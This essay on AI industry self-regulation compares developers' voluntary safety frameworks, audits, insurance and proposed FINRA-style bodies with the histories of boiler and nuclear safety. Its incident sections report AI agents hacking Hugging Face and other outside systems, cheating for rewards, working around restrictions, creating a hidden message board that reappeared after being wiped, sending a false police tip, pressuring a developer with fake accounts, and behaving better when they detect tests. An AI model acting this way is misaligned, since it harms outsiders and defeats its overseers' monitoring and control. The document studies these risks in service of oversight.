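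The audit also cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the scheme, since the White House did not set up a way to monitor it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. By March 2025, about twenty companies had signed, and METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Google, which had a framework, released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that month and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments.

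The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does at least mention audits, which the 2023 commitments lacked. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

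### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks, tightening some commitments and loosening others. The table lists the main changes. The Anthropic entries come mostly from Anthropic's (2026) log of every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests models every six months instead of every three | Weaker | Avoids rushed, poorer tests |
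| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommends a level of security for each danger threshold | Stronger | Shows where theft would matter most |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Stronger | Clarifies when it needs stricter safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Weaker | Other company policies cover it |
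| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them | Weaker | Risk from rivals would already have changed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard | Weaker | Called a minor revision |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation, and models that might resist human control | Stronger | Covers newly recognised risks |
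| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause | Weaker | One company can't do it alone |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Adds regular risk reports and some outside review | Stronger | Makes its decisions more open |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger | None given in the log |

The trust in the last row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. To use its clause about rivals, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still protect its models better than the rival did.

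Anthropic has been unusually frank in its log about small failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the risk minimal and responded to the delay by doubling the time allowed. The company narrowed its requirement on insiders just as it had to meet it, in the same month that it first applied the standard containing that requirement.

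Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 matters most. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The new version has no such requirement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but it turned some future safeguards, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

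Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new policy when announcing it. It had expected its thresholds to provide clear warnings that would persuade rivals and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A trial of real laboratory work in biology took so long that stronger models were available by the end. The US government had also turned towards competition and growth, and no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

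American railways had a similar argument for keeping the link-and-pin coupler in the 1880s, since a new coupler was of little use until other companies bought it too. The argument applies less well to a pause, because a developer that stops training a dangerous model prevents any harm that model would have done, even if its rivals carry on. Anthropic answers that falling behind would leave the frontier to less careful companies. That may be true, but a company that simply wanted to stay ahead would say the same thing.

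Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitment to pause, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Strictly speaking, Anthropic rewrote the commitment before having to keep it, but that distinction did not help anyone who had relied on the promise. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would set the developer back, and Anthropic dropped this one as that time approached.

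Anthropic says that the old policy led it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, which it switched on in May 2025, and that other developers later adopted similar ones. In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. Early members of Responsible Care also graded themselves, but Anthropic publishes much more of its reasoning than they did.

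### What outside reviewers found in 2026

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times and has publicly disagreed with the company. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI (METR, 2026). METR then prepared a second version of its review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to publish.

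In the October review of Anthropic's misalignment claim, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

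That finding undercuts the developers' central claim more than the word "low" suggests. A weak machine can be safe even when people are careless with it, as low-pressure boilers mostly were. If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, each gain in ability removes some of that protection.

In November METR published a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. In the accompanying review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met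 its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the redactions also protect its trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

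Outside evaluators have gained better terms of access during the year. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February to March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, six METR staff received this access on 15 October, along with company computers and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could veto publication of the review that METR released on 20 October.

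*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties couldn't legally audit a client, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

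METR has repeatedly disagreed with its hosts in public, which is decent evidence that it isn't merely being polite to them. Gyges's argument that METR lacks authority is stronger. The nuclear industry's own inspectors could not close Peach Bottom without a federal order, and no comparable order backs METR. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. They think audits able to rule out serious deception by the developer are not yet feasible.

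METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents in October, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### Accidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI acknowledged the following week that its own agents were responsible. CyberScoop found that a monitoring tool had flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but that OpenAI let the run continue until 4 July. The monitoring worked but, as at the Quebec Bridge, the people who received the warning did not stop work in time.

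OpenAI released details of the Hugging Face hack gradually. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Forlini, 2026) reported that other AI executives were publicly asking for more by 24 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two independent firms published theirs the same day. METR, one of the two, had first planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited it back twice when the data proved insufficient. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that some facts remained undisclosed.

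In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that misalignment partly caused the incident. It discussed models that cheated to earn rewards and tampered with the company's systems, and difficult tasks that gave a model no safe way to give up. The agents had also set up a message board to communicate without permission, and it reappeared after being wiped.

Two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and they were online. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the search had missed. Staff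 found it in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the company's examination of itself.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This result is only somewhat reassuring. A method that missed one serious incident in three would still have about a one in five chance of finding all four, and incidents of a known kind are easier to search for. The search also relied partly on Claude, the system whose misconduct it was meant to find.

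Anthropic also changed its explanation. It first told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes another case, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Misconfiguration could not explain this case, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given the model internet access for a test.

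On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

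The August risk report contains further admissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, describes an eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed at the time. Anthropic counts filters of this kind among its old policy's successes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. He credits the company with revealing things it could have kept to itself.

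Few of the manufacturers in earlier accident inquiries were this open. But disclosing failures makes a company look worse than rivals that disclose less. Anthropic has published more about its failures than most of its rivals have, and the public record doesn't show whether it has had more of them.

### Holding back

Developers have also slowed down without a rule requiring it. After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

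Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic paused voluntarily nine months after giving up its promise to pause, having stated in April that it remained free to do so.

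The six-week delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments continued during the delay, which helps explain why the estimate is so low. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and the delay could still be worthwhile if the security work succeeds. Outsiders would need to see what the company fixed in that time to judge whether it did.

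In October Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, published a list of Anthropic's retreats, including its dropped commitment to pause and a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the framework changes as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled some other matters better, including the letter to Congress. He argued that Anthropic has often put safety ahead of profit, and listed costly decisions such as strict filtering of biological questions and the delayed release of its Mythos model.

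Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. They are still the closest thing in AI to the conscientious conduct that the economic model leaves out. They don't prove that conscience was the motive, because a reputation for safety also helps a company sell to cautious businesses.

### Large differences between developers

One careful company would not make the industry safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The institute is not a neutral source, and grades of this kind partly reward publishing documents, as the White House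 audit did.

Tests of behaviour depend less on what a company chooses to publish. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
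| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In a thousand runs, the best of these models would cheat about 8 times and the worst about 628 times. This range shows that developers can greatly reduce this kind of misconduct, at least in tests, but can still sell a model without having done so. Google has models near both ends of the table, so the difference isn't only between careful and careless companies. Both models come from a laboratory with one of the oldest safety frameworks, yet one cheats almost eight times as often as the other.

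The order also doesn't match the companies' reputations. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July, had the lowest cheating rate five months later. It may have learned from the incident, but its newest model may also be better at recognising a test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the Claude models in the institute's scenario, according to XenoSpectrum, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being evaluated. Cotra says it is similarly hard to know from the companies' own alignment tests whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to pass.

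## Whether the conditions behind past successes hold for AI developers

Anthropic's delayed training run and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face suggest opposite forecasts about AI developers, and a few months of conduct is too little evidence to show which event is more typical. Older industries have a longer record, and arguing from it to AI takes four steps.

1. Dangerous industries that governed themselves reached adequate safety only where outside pressures supported them, such as lawsuits, insurers' inspections or a regulator in reserve.
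2. AI developers face some of these pressures and lack others.
3. Nothing else about AI makes up for the missing ones.
4. AI developers who govern themselves will therefore probably control the faults that cost them customers, but may well fail to prevent a catastrophe that falls on outsiders.

### How much the past can support

The claim about older industries is too strong. Five conditions, each of which an industry can meet or fail, make 32 combinations, but only about a dozen industries have records good enough to use. That is too few to determine which conditions are necessary.

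Explosions per mile on American steamboats fell substantially before there was any effective law. Deaths from British boilers fell by more than half while liability was weak and most owners had no inspector. But steamboat and boiler builders had decades of explosions to learn from. AI developers can't reach safety that way if the first big accident does most of the harm.

A weaker claim, that each missing condition makes failure more likely, is easier to defend. Comparisons within one industry support it. Chemical companies in Responsible Care may have prevented some accidents that hurt their own plants, but they didn't cut pollution that mostly harmed others. Texas power companies left their plants exposed to cold weather while winterizing them was voluntary. The weaker claim is enough to forecast what will probably happen.

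| Condition | Where it helped | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Courts make builders pay for harm | Anaesthesia | Partial: ordinary harm only |
| Insurers inspect and price the risk | New England mills | Absent for catastrophes |
| A few firms share a reputation | Nuclear power | Present, but the firms compete fiercely |
| Independent inspectors can trigger a penalty | Nuclear power | Partial: inspectors without penalties |
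| The state can step in | Nuclear power | Partial: real power, few settled rules |

### Lawsuits and the size of the worst case

Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. More than a dozen private suits are also under way. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

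These cases resemble the malpractice claims that pushed anaesthetists to act. The victims are often customers, they know which product was involved, and the company can afford to pay. Liability gives OpenAI a good reason to fix this kind of fault.

A catastrophe, however, could cause damage exceeding an AI developer's annual revenue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, damages of $200 billion would equal nearly three years of revenue.

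*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026) concludes that developers will discount a risk if they could never pay for the damage. This is slightly overstated. Investors in a successful AI company have far more to lose than the owner of a small boiler did, so the threat of ruin should make developers somewhat more careful.

But competition weakens that threat. Suppose a six-month delay would cut the chance of a company-ending accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but add 5 percentage points to the chance that a rival takes the company's market. The owners would lose the same future profits from the accident as from losing the market, so the delay would make them worse off, however much it benefited everyone else.

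Courts also award very little in damages for a near miss. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. If an incident like that had a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm, its expected cost was $2 billion, but the victim could sue only for the harm that occurred. Some scholars would add punitive damages for near misses. Thomas objects that a legislature would first have to define a near miss, and that advances in AI would soon make the definition outdated.

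### Insurance against a catastrophe

Mill insurers cancelled policies on mills they couldn't make safe, and American nuclear operators still fear losing their insurance. AI developers have no comparable insurer. Most insurers that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from corporate policies have received it. Catastrophes are the hardest losses to insure. According to Thomas, even the private pool that insures American reactors offers policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single airliner.

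Uncertain law makes AI even harder to insure. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers can't price the risk until governments set clear standards of liability. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from their policies. They would also require developers who sell to the government to show that their insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

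Trout proposes a narrower and stricter remedy, a law requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised mutual insurer that they own together. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would add no outside judgement. The law would also direct claims to the developer, if possible without requiring victims to prove fault, so that the insurer knows which losses it covers.

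The mutual insurer Trout proposes for AI developers could not pay for the worst case. If five developers shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion. The mutual would be useful for inspecting its members and charging careless ones more, as the factory mutuals did. But the factory mutuals had dozens of fires a year to learn from, and careless mill owners lost their own property. An AI mutual would have neither advantage, and its members would have to show their work to inspectors employed by an insurer their rivals partly own. Trout's plan is still better than a general insurance requirement, which developers might meet with a cheap policy that excludes the important risks.

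### A small group of rivals

AI developers most resemble the nuclear operators in their small number. Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop common safety practices. Thomas reported in April 2026 that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. He calls the forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation. It has no legal authority, no compulsory membership and no government supervisor.

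xAI's absence from the Forum matters because its Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs. But a model from Google, which is a member, cheated even more often, so membership doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Thomas evidently counts only American companies, yet Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the leading closed ones.

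Developers seem to recognise that they share a reputation. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". Nuclear executives reached a similar view after Three Mile Island. But a shared reputation makes firms more careful only if the public can punish them, and customers have so far shown little sign of leaving. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 per cent in the quarter when it disclosed its own break-ins, though it had grown much faster the quarter before.

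Rivalry is a bigger obstacle than numbers. American utilities mostly had regional monopolies in 1979, so one utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers sell competing products to the same customers. They also face antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) treats as the main legal limit on industry self-regulation. An agreement among rivals to release models more slowly could look much like a cartel.

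### Inspectors who can impose a penalty

Brundage and colleagues have proposed the most detailed plan for AI audits. They recommend today's best practice as the minimum for every frontier developer. They want auditors of the leading developers to see more private information, rely less on the company's word and judge the whole company instead of one model. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor the way steamboat owners did under the law of 1838. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could disqualify bad auditors.

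That plan provides well for independence but leaves the penalty for a bad result to others. Open Magazine reports that the White House accord describes four layers of oversight, including outside audits, but these commitments are also voluntary.

Several proposals would have a self-regulatory organisation with legal force impose the penalty. Most borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that almost every American stockbroker must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Around 2024, an article for CEPA, a think tank, suggested the power-grid body NERC as a model for AI. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry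 input.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out how such a body might run.

- Members would elect the industry's governors, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three.
- Models would have to pass safety tests before use, including models that a company runs only internally.
- A charge on computing providers would fund the body and let it pay engineers about $1 million a year.
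- Developers' safety officers might need a licence before they could sign off an evaluation.
- If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, a government supervisor could write one.

The last provision fixes a weakness in the power-grid arrangement, where the federal regulator can order a standard but can't write it. The safety officer's licence would let AI engineers refuse a signature on professional grounds that their employer has to respect, which they have never been able to do.

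The proposed membership test is less convincing. Thomas would start with companies that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. But Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. An equally efficient newcomer could stay outside the scheme. Thomas does allow for case-by-case designation and expects a capability test to replace the threshold eventually.

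Supporters of limited government worry instead that the supervising agency will take over the private body's decisions. An article for the Cato Institute describes how the SEC first meant to keep its power in reserve, then took over more and more of the decisions after Congress expanded its authority in 1975. American courts don't let Congress give coercive power to a private body without public supervision. In one case, an appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Whenever a private AI body tried to stop a release, it would therefore lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

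The article argues for several specialised bodies, each under an agency with expertise in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. That might work well for misuse, but it is poorly suited to misalignment, because a model that pursues the wrong goal could cause trouble in any field.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the same financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role beside public oversight. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) had earlier proposed that governments make companies buy regulation from licensed private regulators. Clark worked at Anthropic, and he and Hadfield warned against relying too much on self-regulation. Thomas replies that the government would have to repeat the private regulators' tests to know whether those regulators were any good.

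No American law has yet created any of these bodies. AI developers have more capable outside inspectors than most industries had at a similar age, but the inspectors still need the developers' consent.

### What governments can already do

In June 2026 the American government showed it could stop a release. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice.

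Peach Bottom's owners took their own inspectors' criticism more seriously after a federal order closed the plant, so the power to order a shutdown matters. But nuclear operators knew which rules they had to meet. Thomas reports that officials lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, and similar ones on OpenAI, through informal negotiations. A developer can't prepare for an unpublished standard, and it may learn that good relations with officials matter more than good engineering.

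Officials also need to understand the models and safeguards they are judging. Law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems can't properly detect the risks of advanced models or judge developers' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal supervisor may change its policy after an election.

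State laws are more stable but weaker. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

European law goes further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three Western regimes and lists the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations as the only one in force. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are a real state backstop, but Ansari finds that nobody has properly worked out how the rules apply when a company runs a model internally. That gap matters here because the agents that attacked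 Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

The threat of new law is stronger than it was a year ago. *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms* (Alexis, 2026) described reports of AI agents accessing bank accounts as the latest pressure on lawmakers. After the November elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature. Self-regulating bodies have usually been strictest when they feared legislation, so some of the developers' recent caution may be a response to that threat.

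### Ways in which AI is harder than older machines

Even a complete set of outside pressures might achieve less with AI than with boilers or reactors, partly because engineers understand the causes of AI failures poorly. The Franklin Institute could burst boilers in a quarry and measure what happened, and inspectors later knew which cracks to look for. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its explanation of its own cybersecurity incidents within weeks. An inspector who doesn't know what causes a fault can't reliably say that a model is free of it.

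Testing is also less trustworthy for AI models. Steamboat inspectors could rely on a pressure test because a boiler responds to pressure the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a model may detect a test and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 real task out of 100, but detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Its measured rate will be 1 in 1,000, and more tests of the same kind will make the company more confident in that wrong number.

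Small incidents are common, but they may be misleading about the risk of large ones. BP's falling injury rate was a poor measure of its risk of a blowout. Similarly, a developer might stop a model from cheating on programming tasks without learning whether a much more capable model would resist control.

Outsiders would bear most of the harm. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to assess its risk. Unregulated builders have less reason to prevent this kind of harm than any other.

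AI is also changing faster than past safety schemes developed, so a scheme that would eventually work could still come too late. American engineers took 30 years to get from a code for testing boilers to a full code for building them. Nuclear plants ran little better ten years after the industry set up its own inspectors. Amodei, by contrast, was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

### Ways in which AI is easier

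The most useful advantage AI developers have over boiler-makers is cheap testing. A company can run a model through the same dangerous situation a thousand times in a day. If the model behaves well every time, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 3 in 1,000, as long as it hasn't recognised the test. This works very well for finding common faults, but ruling out a failure that happens once in a billion tasks would take about three billion clean runs.

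AI developers can also make repairs very quickly. American railways needed 13 years to convert their cars after agreeing on a coupler, while a developer can replace a faulty model for all its customers overnight. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and a quick repair may not fix the cause. OpenAI's agents, for example, set up their unauthorised message board again after it was wiped.

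The public has also become concerned early. Congress began regulating aircraft in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. An essay in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, exaggerates the delay by counting about 50 years, up to the law that created the FAA. Lawmakers usually wait for a disaster before they regulate, but some have regulated AI without waiting for one. The European Union passed its AI Act within two years of ChatGPT's release.

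With these advantages, AI developers may well control everyday faults better than early boiler owners did, and the low cheating rate of OpenAI's best model is a good sign. But easy tests and quick repairs help much less with rare failures that a model might hide than with frequent faults that do limited damage. Lawsuits and insurance are also weakest against those rare failures. The forecast therefore remains probable rather than certain. Better methods for reading a model's internal workings could change it, because inspectors would then depend less on how the model behaves in tests.

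### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Much of the hope for AI self-regulation rests on one success, that of the nuclear operators' own inspectors, so it matters whether nuclear power is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and collects the main objections to doing so. These are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about its risks and future course.

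Most of these objections concern nuclear weapons and treaties, but they also apply to power plants. A nuclear inspector visits a fixed site with a familiar design and watches a known crew, whereas an AI model may run in millions of places at once, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. The nuclear operators might not have succeeded under those conditions, even with the same inspectors and penalties.

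Hatz replies that the differences between two technologies can make comparing them useful. The comparison can show, for example, that a policy worked for reactors for a reason that doesn't hold for AI. This is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but it doesn't support copying it. The objections to the comparison weaken optimistic conclusions much more than pessimistic ones, because they add reasons why a scheme that worked for reactors might fail for AI.

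### The best case for industry-led schemes

Gavoor thinks American agencies are losing the ability to regulate AI well. Congress is slow and divided, courts no longer defer to agencies' reading of the law as they once did, and each president brings a different policy. He concludes that industry bodies will do much of the near-term work, an argument that doesn't depend on trusting the developers. He would strengthen these bodies with audits, fair procedures and real sanctions, such as the loss of membership or certification. Federal agencies could reward good performance when they buy AI systems.

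Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, call voluntary standards written through an open process the most promising "second-best" approach, and point to the success of such standards with earlier digital technologies. But many of those standards let products work together, so each company gained by adopting them. A safety standard often costs a company money and mainly protects other people.

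Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use better comparisons, aviation and nuclear power. They find that industry groups were important to safety in both, because firms could contribute expertise and money to problems as they emerged. They address some recommendations to the Frontier Model Forum and others to national regulators. Their evidence supports industry bodies as a useful addition to regulation, but airlines and nuclear operators both worked under a strong federal regulator, so neither case shows what an industry body would achieve without one.

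*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds a mechanism that barely appears in the older record. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and reports that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Scarce engineers may well have more influence over AI companies than they ever had over bridge builders. But recruits can reward only practices they can see, and Amodei gives no figures. He also admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

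Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Gavoor's case is stronger because it would still hold if the developers were no better than other companies. However, the City Journal essay that recommends his paper to technology executives calls self-regulation close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and quotes him as writing that companies adopt it partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". Fairbairn hoped his boiler inspectors would do the same, and they probably did delay public inspection. An AI scheme that removed the threat of law might also remove its members' main reason to take it seriously.

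### Developers who ask for limits

The developers no longer argue that voluntary restraint is enough. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal rules, and Amodei asked for compulsory testing. In July Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body like FINRA to be working before the end of the year. In September Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle.

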